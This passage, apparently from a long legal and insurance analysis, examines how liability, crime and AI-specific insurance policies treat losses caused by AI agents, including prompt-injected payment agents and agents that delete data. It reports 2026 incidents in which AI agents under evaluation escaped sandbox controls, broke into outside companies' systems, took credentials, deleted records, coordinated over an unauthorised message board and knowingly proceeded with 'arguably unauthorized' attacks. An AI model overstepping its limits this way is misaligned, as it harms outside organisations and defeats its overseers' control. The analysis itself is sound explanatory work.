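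The state's highest court disagreed. It looked at events from the employer's point of view and held that the abuse could be an unexpected and independent result of careless hiring. The employee's own wilful act was uninsurable, but that did not rule out cover for the employer. Justice Liu agreed with the result but thought the majority had misidentified the accident. He wrote that hiring is a deliberate act and that the accident was what the employee did afterwards. His reasoning suits AI agents well, because deploying an agent is also deliberate.

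The decision is limited because it relied on the employer's own negligence. The court distinguished this from liability that is "merely vicarious or derivative", where someone is legally responsible for another's wrong without being at fault. The D&O Diary's *2023 Survey of Significant Decisions Involving California Section 533* (2024) notes that section 533 does not generally bar cover for vicarious liability. But a policy may still require an accident, and the court did not decide whether an employee's deliberate wrong counts as an accident when the employer was not negligent.

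### Agents that acted against outsiders in 2026

Three AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their models had entered other organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into Hugging Face's systems and took credentials and some private data, mostly while looking for answers to test tasks they could not solve. OpenAI had told the agents to attack practice targets, and calls the intrusion an example of "dangerous actions that no human directed".

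Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models gained access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic added a fourth incident in a later review. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Meta as similarly saying that a misconfiguration by Irregular, its outside tester, had given a model internet access. The model then exploited a flaw in another company's service.

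OpenAI said that the British government's AI Security Institute had identified 19 other events in one evaluation, two involving an OpenAI model and the rest involving another lab's models.

Insurance Journal wrote in August that the three companies' incidents had caused no reported damage. Anthropic's later review, however, mentions that one model deleted records at a real company. None of the three disclosures describes an insurance claim, but they provide realistic facts for testing the arguments a business and its liability insurer would make.

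### The argument that software intends nothing

A business could argue that software cannot intend harm, so whatever its agent did was an accident. Ayres and Balkin (2024) support that premise in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They argue that current AI agents do not have intentions as humans do, and that rules which depend on intention might therefore let companies that use the agents escape liability. Ayres and Balkin would hold those companies to objective standards, such as reasonable care in designing, training and supervising an agent, so that a company does not owe a lower duty because it has replaced a person with software.

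Ayres and Balkin write about liability, not insurance, but this part of their proposal would help a policyholder. It would make the company liable for negligence, which California courts treat as a kind of accident.

Where a legal rule requires intention, Ayres and Balkin would presume that AI programs intend the "reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions". An insurer could cite this presumption to argue that the agent's damage was intended and therefore not covered. But the presumption is meant to make somebody answer for the harm, and using it to deny cover could leave the victim suing a company that cannot pay. The Restatement of Torts, which Ayres and Balkin cite on ascribed intention, is also narrower than their presumption, because it requires the actor to know that the harm is certain or substantially certain, and many foreseeable harms are unlikely.

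The facts could make it awkward to deny that the agent had any purpose. One OpenAI agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then weighed this against reaching its goal. One of Anthropic's models recognised that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise. Such notes are imperfect evidence. Anthropic first said that its models had believed they were in a simulation, but later regretted basing such strong claims on the models' own statements.

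The business doesn't need to win this argument, because it can say that it did not want or expect the harm, whatever the agent was trying to do. In Ledesma & Meyer's case, the employee had acted wilfully, but his conduct could still be an accident for his employer.

This changes which comparison helps the business. In claim B, it does better if the agent is treated as a machine, because a deceived employee's payment may be voluntary. When it seeks liability cover, it helps to compare the agent to a disobedient employee, whose decision comes between the company's choice and the harm. The business can still compare the agent to a machine, since the California Supreme Court had held decades earlier that a supplier of aluminium doors was covered when the doors unexpectedly failed after installation.

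### The argument that the agent's purpose is the company's

The insurer could reply that the law should attribute the agent's purpose to the company that deployed it. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, without making the system a legal person. The law firm Jones Walker explains that, under this proposal, courts could attribute the conduct to developers, deployers, integrators or users.

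Insurers have made a similar argument about human agents. In the California Court of Appeal's *Nuffer v. Insurance Co. of North America*, the insurer argued that section 533 barred a claim because the insured's agent, who held a general power of attorney, had wilfully caused the loss. It relied on the rule that an agent's act within the scope of its authority is the principal's act. But the opinion also quotes *Arenson*, which describes section 533 as aimed at the insured's "own wilful wrong". A principal who did not order or take part in the agent's act has not committed such a wrong.

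A court could accept Gervais and Nay's theory and still order the insurer to pay. They would treat conduct as intentional only for particular legal purposes, so the company might answer to the victim for a deliberate intrusion without having intended it under its policy. The father in *Arenson* was in much the same position. A statute made him pay for his son's fire, but the fire did not become his own wilful act. (The court described his policy as covering liability imposed by law, without mentioning an accident requirement like the one in Ledesma & Meyer's policy.)

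The victim's allegations may therefore affect cover. If the supplier alleges that the company failed to supervise its agent, the claim resembles the student's claim against Ledesma & Meyer. Cover is less certain if the supplier alleges only that the company must answer for the agent's deliberate act, so a supplier that wants an insurer to pay has good reason to plead negligence.

The argument for attributing intent to the company is much stronger when someone at the top of the company intended the act. If the chief executive tells an agent to break into a competitor's database, the wilful act is the company's own and section 533 bars cover. But if a junior employee does the same against company rules, the case is closer to Ledesma & Meyer.

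### The argument that the company knew the risk

An insurer might instead accept that nobody at the company wanted the harm, but argue that the company knew about the risk and went ahead. A decision about social media gives this argument some support. Meta faces thousands of lawsuits alleging that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. In *Hartford Casualty Insurance Co. v. Instagram, LLC* (2026), a trial judge in the Delaware Superior Court, applying California law, held that Meta's insurers did not have to defend the company. This was a considerable win for the insurers, because California law requires an insurer to defend any claim that might turn out to be covered.

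The judge asked whether the lawsuits alleged anything other than deliberate conduct and, if not, whether some additional, independent and unforeseen event had caused the harm. Carlton Fields' *No Accident, No Duty to Defend* explains that the judge found only deliberate conduct, because Meta had chosen features to maximise use, and no independent event, because the platforms to which children became addicted were designed for that purpose. Meta lost despite arguing that knowing a harm is possible is different from knowing it is practically certain, a distinction from asbestos litigation.

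Law360's *Meta Coverage Ruling Could Erode Broad Duty To Defend* points out that the court treated voluntary business decisions as deliberate even when the plaintiffs called them negligent. That reasoning alone would be hard to reconcile with Ledesma & Meyer's case, since hiring an employee is also a voluntary business decision. The two rulings are consistent if the difference is whether the business decision was meant to produce what followed. The abuse had nothing to do with the employee's job, whereas Meta allegedly designed its platforms for heavy use.

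Most of the 2026 incidents look more like the employer's case. A misconfiguration is not a deliberate choice, so Anthropic and Meta could answer the first question in their favour. OpenAI would have more difficulty, because it chose to run the tests with reduced safeguards and had told the agents to find and exploit weaknesses. But it had not chosen Hugging Face as a target, and the agents got out through previously unknown flaws, which looks like an additional and unforeseen event.

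An ordinary business could come closer to Meta's position in the social media cases. Suppose it tells an AI sales agent to maximise subscriptions, and the agent succeeds by pestering vulnerable customers until they sign up. The harm then results from the agent doing what the company asked, so an insurer could argue that no independent event occurred.

### When a warning makes harm "expected"

Any company that deploys an agent now has some warning that the agent could harm outsiders. After Meta's disclosure, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) published a letter warning that gaps in testing could let a future model compromise critical infrastructure, financial systems or sensitive data. If a general warning were enough to make harm expected, liability insurance would cover very little, since every motorist knows that driving can cause deaths.

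The better test, which Meta proposed, is whether the company knew that harm was practically certain. The answer depends on how specific the warning was and what the company did about it.

| What the company knew | Example | Was a later attack expected? |
|---|---|---|
| Officials warn that agents could attack outsiders | The senator's letter | No |
| Other companies' agents have done so | Any deployer after July 2026 | Probably not |
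| Its own model has shown milder forms of the behaviour | Anthropic's earlier safety reports | Probably not, but this is evidence of negligence |
| Its staff saw its agents breaking their limits, and work continued | OpenAI before the Hugging Face intrusion | Leans against |
| The same agent has attacked an outsider, and the company changed nothing | Invented | Yes |

These are estimates, and a court that followed the Delaware decision closely might never reach the question of practical certainty.

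OpenAI's case is the hardest. In late May, an internal team saw agents communicating through an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and that on-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation. After an outage in early July, the security team removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the affected system and let evaluations resume. The intrusion into Hugging Face began within days.

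An insurer would argue that OpenAI had seen its agents escape and let them continue. OpenAI could reply that the earlier activity had not involved breaking into another company, that it had tried to fix the problem, and that the leaders handling the July response did not know about the message board. A court would have to decide whose knowledge counted, as it would in a dispute over consent. OpenAI has since said that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". In saying so, it admitted carelessness, which liability insurance exists to cover, but did not admit that it had expected an attack.

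A company that carries out many agent runs can expect a few to go wrong, but it has no reason to expect harm from any particular one. Anthropic initially found six problem runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Similarly, a supermarket chain knows that some customers will slip this year, and its insurer still treats each fall as an accident.

That reasoning fails when the rate of harmful actions is high. Anthropic recreated a misconfigured test in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models were willing about 30% of the time. At 30%, ten independent runs would have a 97% chance of producing at least one such action. A company that knew these figures and ran the same task on the open internet could hardly call the result unexpected. However, Anthropic is cautious about how far the simulated results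 apply to the real world, and a policyholder could fairly raise the same doubt.

### Professional and technology errors cover

A business may avoid the dispute over accidents by claiming on its technology errors and omissions policy, which usually does not require an accident. Such a policy is also better suited to claims for damaged data, because the standard American general liability form does not treat electronic data as tangible property. The supplier's $600,000 claim might therefore fail under the general liability policy even if everyone agreed that the deletion was an accident.

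Errors and omissions cover is mainly for claims by clients. It fits well if a software company's agent deletes a customer's records while providing a service. Hugging Face was not the customer in OpenAI's internal test, so a claim by it would fit less well, and OpenAI might have to rely on the liability part of a cyber policy. Meta, however, was Irregular's client. If Meta had to compensate the company its model attacked, and then sought the money from Irregular over the misconfiguration, that would be a typical errors and omissions claim.

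A business whose agent injures someone could have no cover under either its general liability policy or its errors policy. Barnes & Thornburg's *Insurance Coverage for Emerging AI and Social Media Liabilities* (2026) warns that other policies are often written to exclude losses that general liability insurance would normally cover. An errors policy may exclude bodily injury for that reason. If a court following the Delaware decision found no accident, the general liability insurer would not pay either.

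*Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) reports another likely dispute, in which the business blames the developer for an agent's mistake and the developer says the business misconfigured the agent or gave it too much access. Each would probably notify its own errors insurer. Some insurers, including CFC, have added wording to these policies that expressly covers AI. In California, even express wording would not cover a wilful act by the insured, because section 533 applies to errors policies too.

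## New policy wordings for AI

Most commercial policies last a year, so an insurer can change the wording at renewal to settle whether future losses are covered. It does not have to wait for a court to decide whether an AI agent's act was authorised, accidental or intended. Some of the new wordings exclude losses that involve AI, and others expressly cover a few kinds of these losses. Under the exclusions, who authorised the act usually makes no difference, and the dispute is about whether AI contributed to the loss.

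### Two earlier rewrites

Insurers dealt with tricked employees by adding new policy wordings. ISO's social engineering endorsement was in use by 2015, before the appeals in Apache's, Medidata's and American Tooling's cases. Appeals courts later began to hold that a tricked employee's payment could be computer fraud. By then, some policies, such as SJ Computers', covered these payments only under the smaller social engineering limit, so their cover no longer depended on whether the payment was computer fraud. Reed Smith's *Navigating cyber risk* warns that cyber policies, too, often exclude voluntary transfers and authorised access. It advises businesses to ask for carve-backs, which are exceptions that restore cover when someone was deceived.

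The second rewrite concerned "silent cyber", meaning losses from computer failures or attacks that might fall under policies written for other risks, such as property damage. In July 2019, Lloyd's of London, a market in which many separate insurers sell cover, issued the bulletin *Providing clarity for Lloyd’s customers on coverage for cyber exposures* (Dunn, 2019). It required every policy to either exclude cyber losses or expressly cover them. The rule applied first to policies starting in 2020 that covered damage to the insured's own property, then to liability insurance and reinsurance, with the final stage in July 2021 (Lloyd’s, 2022).

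Lloyd's silent cyber mandate required clarity, but an insurer could comply by removing cover. Insurance Post's *Marsh raises concerns over syndicates' response to Lloyd's silent cyber mandate* reported at the time that businesses could face surprising changes at their January renewals. According to Reinsurance News, Lloyd's said in its second-quarter message for 2026 that it was still not always clear whether underwriters meant their cyber policies to cover liability.

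The bulletin's definition of cyber risk included accidental acts and loss of data as well as attacks. An agent that deletes its owner's records would probably count as a cyber event, so a Lloyd's property policy should already explicitly cover or exclude the loss. The bulletin does not mention tricked employees or AI. Leung and colleagues have urged American regulators to consider a similar standard for disclosing AI cover.

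### Verisk's generative AI exclusions

Verisk, ISO's parent company, has written three optional exclusions for general liability policies, with a January 2026 edition date. PropertyCasualty360's *General Liability Endorsements* (2025) reproduces them. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes harm "arising out of" generative AI from both Coverage A, which covers injury and property damage, and Coverage B, which covers wrongs such as defamation. CG 40 48 changes only Coverage B. CG 35 08 applies to separate cover for harm caused by a business's products or finished work.

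All three define generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model" that is trained on data and has "the ability to create content or responses", including text and code. An agent built on a language model fits this definition, even if the harm comes from what it did rather than what it wrote. Verisk drew on definitions from government bodies and insurance regulators, according to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Regulators have reason to define AI broadly so that little escapes their oversight, but a broad definition in an exclusion reduces cover.

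None of this affects the business's own $600,000 loss in claims A, B and C, which general liability insurance never covered. CG 40 47 matters if an agent that controls a building's heating overrides a temperature limit and a tenant is scalded. Without the exclusion, the company and its insurer might dispute whether the injury was an accident from the company's point of view. The insurer only has to show that the injury arose out of the agent if the policy includes the exclusion, whether or not anyone permitted the agent to change the setting.

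The new forms give a business some support for arguing that its older policy covers AI losses. PropertyCasualty360 says that adding one of the exclusions will generally reduce cover, which implies that a policy without it covers at least some of these losses. But it also says that ISO's general liability policies were never written with AI losses in mind and that the exclusions clarify the intent. A court would give more weight to the older policy's own words than to a commentary on a later form.

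### Berkley's absolute exclusion

W. R. Berkley's form PC 51380 excludes claims "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" the use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity". Its listed examples include inadequate AI policies or training, promises made by a chatbot, and the insured's failure to detect content that a third party created with AI. It applies to directors and officers, errors and omissions, and fiduciary liability insurance. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, by lawyers at Hunton, sets out the text.

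That last example could affect a business that uses no AI at all. Suppose that after claim A the company's shareholders sue its directors for allowing weak payment controls. If the fraudster wrote the invoice with AI, the insurer could refuse to defend the directors, even though this policy would never have covered the theft itself. The exclusion is worse for a software company whose agent deletes a customer's records. Errors and omissions insurance would ordinarily be the best fit for the customer's claim, but the exclusion removes that cover whether the agent was deceived, disobeyed its instructions or followed them.

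Berkley defines AI as any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The Hunton lawyers doubt that the brokers, claims handlers and judges who must apply this definition can understand it. A spam filter that has learned to recognise junk mail arguably meets the definition. If the filter lets a fraudster's email through, an insurer could argue that the resulting claim is attributable to AI.

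Other insurers limit their exclusions in ways that change which claims are excluded. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes an exclusion that applies only to generative AI used "by the insured". It would not apply to claim A, even if the fraudster used a deepfake, but it would apply to the company's own agent in claims B and C. The clause also uses the phrase "in any way involving", which is wider than anything in Verisk's forms. Policyholder Pulse finds the same phrase in an exclusion from Hamilton Insurance Group.

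### How far "arising out of" reaches

Computer fraud cover pays for loss "resulting directly from" a fraud, and some courts have required an immediate connection between the fraud and the loss. "Arising out of" suggests a much looser connection. If an insurer used "resulting directly from" in its insuring agreement and "arising out of" in an AI exclusion, a distant connection with AI might be enough to exclude a loss when an equally distant connection with a computer was too weak to bring it within cover.

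The CG 40 47 exclusion may apply when AI is only one factor in a loss, according to the broker Gallagher's *What construction companies should know*. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, gives the example of a contractor that uses AI for one estimate on an otherwise conventional job. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply.

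Suppose a shop manager asks a chatbot to draft the cleaning rota, the rota leaves out Thursday afternoons, and a customer slips on a wet floor one Thursday afternoon. The injury would not have happened without the chatbot, so on the broadest reading of an exclusion, it arose out of generative AI. Courts usually read exclusions narrowly, which gives them good reason to reject that result, and Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage* (2026) suggests negotiating an exception for incidental use. The insurer's case is much stronger when an AI agent causes the damage directly, because AI is then the main cause.

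Neither CG 40 47 nor PC 51380 amends a crime policy. If an insurer put similar wording into one, it would weaken claim B more than claim A. In claim A, the insurer would have to prove that an unidentified fraudster had used AI. In claim B, the business would itself establish that AI was involved, because its best argument for computer fraud cover is that the fraudster tricked a machine. That argument could win the business $575,000 under the existing wording, but could leave it with nothing under the new wording.

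### Endorsements that add cover

Coalition's Deepfake Response Endorsement applies only to video, images or audio that a third party has made or altered with AI and that falsely depict an executive or employee, or misrepresent the business's products. National Law Review's *Cyber Insurer Offers Product for Deepfakes* (2025) quotes the definition. The endorsement provides up to $250,000 at no extra premium, according to *Coalition Adds Deepfake Response Endorsement* (Jones, 2026). It pays for a forensic report, legal work to have the deepfake taken down, and public relations help.

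The endorsement does not replace stolen money. In claim A, it might pay for an expert to examine a fake video call that accompanied the invoice, but recovery of the $600,000 would depend on the policy's cover for payment fraud. The endorsement pays nothing for claim B, because white text on an invoice is not a deepfake, or for claim C, because no third party is involved.

Another Coalition endorsement, from 2024, is more relevant to agents. Coalition says it expands the definition of a security failure to include an "AI security event", in which AI technology caused a failure of computer systems' security. The endorsement also extends payment fraud cover to fraudulent instructions sent using deepfakes "or any other artificial intelligence technology". Coalition has since added AI wording to its standard cyber policy, which Insurance Journal describes as expressly covering "machine learning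 exploits".

That helps a business whose agent leaks data. Coalition's *AI Coverage* matches a prompt injection that extracts customer records to the policy's cover for breach costs, so the business should not have to argue about whether the attacker gained unauthorised access. But every example of payment fraud on the same page involves a deceived employee. In claim B, the business could say that its agent's order to the bank was a fraudulent instruction sent using AI. The wording allows that reading, although Coalition announced it as a response to criminals who use AI. A business that pays its suppliers through an agent should get a written answer on this point before it buys the policy.

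For claim C, Coalition's *Active Insurance is Built to Dominate the AI Risk Landscape* (2026) lists an agent accidentally deleting a database as an example of AI causing a loss by itself, and promises that Coalition's cover is "built to absorb" the consequences. This is marketing, and the policy's terms prevail over it. An "AI security event" still requires a security failure, so PocketOS would have to explain how security failed when its host accepted a valid token. A system failure clause might avoid that problem.

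AXA XL's endorsement would probably not cover any of the three claims. AXA XL (2024) wrote it for companies that build their own generative AI models, and it covers corrupted training data, the negligent use of material without permission, and liability under the European Union's AI Act. Insurance Post's *Axa XL extends cyber cover to internal GenAI risks* notes that the endorsement does not cover risks from popular chatbots such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot.

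Corrupting training data differs from prompt injection, which affects what a finished model reads. The two are more alike when a company trains its own payment model on past invoices and a fraudster plants false ones among them. The endorsement might then pay to clean up the data, even if the fraudster had permission to send invoices. It is much less likely to cover money the model later sent to the fraudster, because AXA XL's description mentions clean-up costs and litigation but not theft.

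### Stand-alone AI policies

Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, sell liability policies designed for AI. Leung and colleagues list limits of $25 million for Armilla and $50 million for AIUC, whose policy is tied to an audit against its own standard for agents. The policies cover events including AI model errors and agent failures, so a customer harmed by an agent can be compensated without proof that a hacker broke in. The Star reports that Armilla tests a model before insuring it and avoids medical diagnostics and mental health applications.

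Whether an act was authorised could still matter under these policies, because whether an agent has failed depends on what it was supposed to do. An agent that obeys instructions hidden in white text on an invoice has plainly failed. An agent that pays a forged invoice good enough to fool a careful clerk may have worked as well as anyone could expect. If a manager gives a vague order to delete inactive customers, the insurer may argue that the fault lay in the instruction rather than the agent. The written permissions that matter to a claim for unauthorised access would also be evidence of what the agent was supposed to do.

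The larger problem for claims B and C is that liability insurance does not pay for the company's own loss. Munich Re's aiSure could cover that loss indirectly. The seller of an AI product guarantees its performance to customers, and Munich Re insures the guarantee. If the product does not perform as guaranteed, the customer can claim under the guarantee without proving a security failure or a lack of consent.

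However, a guarantee about average performance may be no use after one expensive mistake. Suppose the seller of a payment agent guarantees that 99.9% of payments will be correct, and the agent makes 10,000 payments in a month. The agent can make ten mistakes without breaching the guarantee. If one payment of $600,000 goes to the wrong account and the rest are correct, the agent's accuracy is 99.99% and nobody owes the business anything. A guarantee measured in money lost would suit claims B and C better.

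| Wording | Claim A: tricked employee | Claim B: deceived agent | Claim C: misaligned agent | Does "authorised" still matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | No effect | No effect | Excludes injury to others, but does not affect the company's own loss | No |
| PC 51380 | May exclude a later suit against directors | May exclude a later suit against directors | Excludes a client's claim | No |
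| Coalition deepfake endorsement | Response costs only, and only after a deepfake | Nothing | Nothing | No |
| Coalition's wider AI wording | Covered as payment fraud | Unclear | Leans towards cover for lost data | Less, but security must still fail |
| AXA XL endorsement | Nothing | Nothing, unless the fraudster corrupted training data | Nothing | No |
| Armilla and AIUC liability policies | Nothing | Pays only if others claim | Pays only if others claim | Yes, in deciding whether the agent failed |
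| Munich Re guarantee | Nothing | Pays if performance falls below the guarantee | Pays if performance falls below the guarantee | No |

These are estimates based largely on published descriptions, and limits and other exclusions would also apply.

### Mapping 55 threats against 26 products

Leung and colleagues tried to chart the whole market as it stood in May 2026. They listed 55 threats, from prompt injection to deepfake fraud, and compared each with 26 insurance products. Fourteen of the products offer AI cover, six are older types of policy such as cyber and crime, and six are exclusions or expected exclusions. Three people separately coded each of the 1,430 combinations as affirmative cover, silent, excluded, or no public position. They used language models to help find sources and check consistency, and settled disagreements by discussion.

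The coders found affirmative cover in 243 combinations, silence in 127 and exclusion in 91. The other 969 had no clear public position. Cover was affirmative in about 53% of the combinations that had one. The matrix shows five products as covering "rogue agents", the threat most like claim C, including products from Armilla, AIUC and Coalition.

These figures measure what insurers say in public, not what their contracts say or which claims they pay. The coders recorded affirmative cover if a product page named a threat, so the total is an upper bound, as Leung and colleagues acknowledge. A business whose insurer advertises cover for prompt injection could still lose claim B because of a sublimit, or because the policy pays only when others sue.

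The totals also depend on which products the table includes. More than half the columns are AI products, and each column counts equally, however many businesses buy the product. Verisk's exclusions, which any American insurer using ISO forms can adopt, account for only three of the 91 exclusions because the coders read them narrowly, while Berkley's form accounts for 39. The study's evidence is strongest on the variety of wordings on offer, and it does not show that most AI losses are insured.

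A companion study gives another reason for caution. It compared the same threats with 3,054 reported incidents and found none involving model drift, the gradual decline in a model's accuracy as conditions change. Deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent threat, yet only three products purportedly covered it, compared with seven for model drift.

### The position in autumn 2026

Exclusions have spread quickly in filings with state regulators. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 generative AI exclusion records by the end of July 2026, up from none in mid-2025, and 2,369 were in force. Rosanes reports that all but 123 were for types of policy that contractors and small businesses commonly buy, such as general liability. The count is of state-level records, so it does not measure how many businesses have an exclusion in their policies.

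Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risk to underwriters, also cautions in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that an insurer that has filed an exclusion has not necessarily applied it. She still thinks that many companies have lost cover they assumed they had, often without notice, and that exclusions are entering contracts faster than AI cover is growing.

Cyber insurance has changed less. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* calls it the most stable source of AI cover for now, and Hinton reported in September that exclusions were spreading faster outside cyber policies than inside them. RAND, a research organisation, found the same month that most insurers remained silent about AI. The older arguments about unauthorised access, consent and direct loss therefore still matter most for claims B and C.

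No court had given a leading ruling on the new exclusions by July, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted there, expects the first disputes to concern errors and omissions or directors and officers insurance. Such disputes would be an early test of Berkley's definition of AI.

### Are the exclusions justified?

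Insurers argue that they should not have to pay for risks they did not price. Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's forms, told Insurance Journal that without exclusions an underwriter might refuse to insure a business at all. The head of Testudo, which sells AI cover, told S&P Global that traditional underwriters worry about "silently covering a risk that they don't really understand". According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026), insurers also fear that one faulty model could cause losses at many businesses at once, because so many rely on the same few providers.

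Policyholders have a good argument against broad AI exclusions. An insurer may be unable to price the risk of an agent that controls machinery, but it has long experience of customers slipping on wet floors, and that risk is not new just because a chatbot helped schedule the cleaning. Broad wording also replaces old disputes with new ones. A business that once had to prove unauthorised access may now dispute whether its software "infers", or whether a loss arose out of AI at all.

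The comparison with silent cyber is less favourable to insurers than it seems. When ISO addressed cyber risk in general liability policies, businesses could buy separate cyber insurance, but Trades Coverage found no equivalent AI policy for contractors from state-licensed ("admitted") insurers. Specialist non-admitted insurers may offer one, but a small contractor will look for a replacement only if it knows it has lost cover.

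Competition may limit the damage. McMullin expects some insurers to avoid broad exclusions because customers dislike them, and others to charge extra for the risk. An insurer that mainly fears the failure of a shared model could also exclude only that event and still cover ordinary claims. None of the exclusions described here does this, although Leung and colleagues expect exclusions for failures at AI providers to be among the next wordings insurers try.

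## What each classification does to deployment decisions

A business choosing between a clerk and an AI agent will compare their cost, speed and error rates. It should also compare how much of a loss it would bear itself in each case, which depends on how its insurer or a court would classify the loss. A difference in classification can make an agent look cheaper than a clerk who is just as easy to deceive, and it can change how carefully the business supervises the agent.

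### A clerk or an agent

Suppose the standard $600,000 loss has a 1% chance of happening in any year, whether a clerk or an agent pays the invoices. If the loss counts as computer fraud, the business bears only its $25,000 retention, an expected uninsured loss of $250 a year. If the loss falls under the social engineering sublimit, the business bears $500,000, or $5,000 a year on average. If no policy pays, it bears the full $600,000, or $6,000 a year on average.

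In a court that followed Apache's case, a clerk's mistaken payment would probably count only as social engineering, while an agent's might count as computer fraud. If so, replacing the clerk with an agent would cut the business's expected uninsured loss from $5,000 to $250 a year, although the agent is no safer. The business could use a much less safe agent, with up to a 20% chance of causing the loss each year, before its expected uninsured loss exceeded the clerk's. At 20%, the insurer would pay an average of $115,000 a year.

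SJ Computers' wording has the opposite effect. The insurer pays $100,000 if a fraudster deceives an employee, but quite possibly nothing if the fraudster deceives only an AI agent. Replacing the clerk with an agent raises the expected uninsured loss from $5,000 to $6,000, so the agent must be about a sixth less likely than the clerk to cause the loss to break even.

Both results assume that the premium stays the same. In the first example, the insurer's expected payment rises from $1,000 to $5,750, and adding the difference to the premium would cancel the agent's advantage. In the second, the expected payment falls from $1,000 to nothing, and an equal reduction in the premium would cancel the penalty. But an insurer can make these adjustments only if it asks whether a person or an agent pays the invoices. Most cyber insurers base premiums on a company's revenue and industry, according to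 *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025). If crime insurers do the same, a company's premium may not change when it automates its payments.

These sums are small next to a clerk's salary, so cover alone will rarely decide whether a company automates. But the averages understate the effect on a small company, since an uninsured loss of $500,000 could bankrupt it. Cover is more likely to influence decisions with less money at stake, such as whether a manager should approve the agent's payments.

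### How insurance affects care

Insured people sometimes take less care because somebody else will pay for the damage, a problem called moral hazard. A simple model shows when this happens. Let *x* be what the business spends on precautions each year, *p(x)* the chance of a loss, *L* the size of the loss and *I* the part that insurance pays. The chance of a loss falls as spending rises. If the premium is fixed, the business chooses *x* to minimise

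*x + p(x)(L − I)*.

An insured business spends on precautions only while another dollar saves it more than a dollar of expected uninsured loss, so it spends less as the insured amount, *I*, rises. The total cost, including the insurer's payments, is *x + p(x)L*, where *x* is spending on precautions, *p(x)* is the probability of a loss and *L* is its size. The business takes less care than would minimise this total because it ignores the part of the loss that the insurer pays.

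Suppose each $1,000 spent on precautions halves the chance of the standard loss. The table shows the cost of the precautions plus the expected uninsured loss.

| Precautions per year | Chance of loss | Business bears $25,000 (computer fraud) | Business bears $500,000 (social engineering) | Business bears $600,000 (no cover) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1% | **$250** | $5,000 | $6,000 |
| $1,000 | 0.5% | $1,125 | $3,500 | $4,000 |
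| $2,000 | 0.25% | $2,063 | **$3,250** | **$3,500** |
| $3,000 | 0.125% | $3,031 | $3,625 | $3,750 |

An uninsured business spends $2,000 on precautions. A business with only social engineering cover spends the same, because the low sublimit leaves it with most of the loss. A business with computer fraud cover spends nothing, because the first $1,000 of precautions would save it only $125.

The insurer can correct this if it observes *x* and charges a premium of *p(x)I*. The business then pays *x + p(x)(L − I) + p(x)I*, or *x + p(x)L*. It faces the whole expected loss again, so it chooses $2,000 of precautions. With computer fraud cover, its expected yearly cost is $2,000 for precautions, $1,437.50 for the premium and $62.50 for uninsured loss. The total of $3,500 is the same as without insurance, but if a loss occurs, the business bears $25,000 of it instead of $600,000.

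This result requires the insurer to know what precautions the business takes and how much they help. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) treats an estimate of how prevention changes losses as essential for charging customers different premiums. For agents, Zhu suggests looking at the authority the business has delegated, the approvals it requires and the systems the agent may modify. An insurer can check all of these without understanding how the model works internally.

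A policy that excludes AI losses also leaves the business to bear them in full. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes insurers as regulating AI "by withdrawal", because many businesses cannot in practice do what they cannot insure. In the model, a business takes as much care under an exclusion as under perfect pricing, but it keeps the risk of a ruinous year. Some businesses might therefore keep a clerk instead of using an AI agent, even if the agent would be safer.

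### Harm that the deployer never pays for

Even with perfect pricing, the business faces only the losses that it or its insurer would pay. Suppose the agent's mistake also exposes customers' bank details and costs them $600,000 (*H*) that they never recover. The total cost to everyone, *x + p(x)(L + H)*, is lowest at $3,000 of precautions. The business still minimises *x + p(x)L* and stops at $2,000. Spending another $1,000 would save the business $750 and its customers $750, but the customers' saving doesn't appear in the business's accounts or premium.

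Customers might go uncompensated because they cannot trace the leak to the agent, or because no law makes the business liable. In comments on a draft Californian report about advanced AI, Weil and Arnold (2025) argued that insurance without liability will not make companies pay for the harm they cause.

Liability may not be enough either if the company is short of money. A company with $150,000 cannot lose more than that, however much it owes. On the figures above, it would spend nothing on precautions, because the first $1,000 would save it only $750. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists judgment-proofness among the problems that insurance can reduce. An insurer that must pay the full claim has reason to charge for the full risk. However, a company with little to lose may not buy the policy unless the law requires it.

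A liability insurer also pays only for proven liability, which may be less than the harm. Trout (2026) concedes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that such an insurer may gain more from spending on lawyers than on safety. Some lawyers supplied by cyber insurers have stopped forensic firms from sharing their findings with the attacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This reduces the insurer's expected payment but makes it harder for the company to prevent the next attack.

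### Permissions, caps and logs

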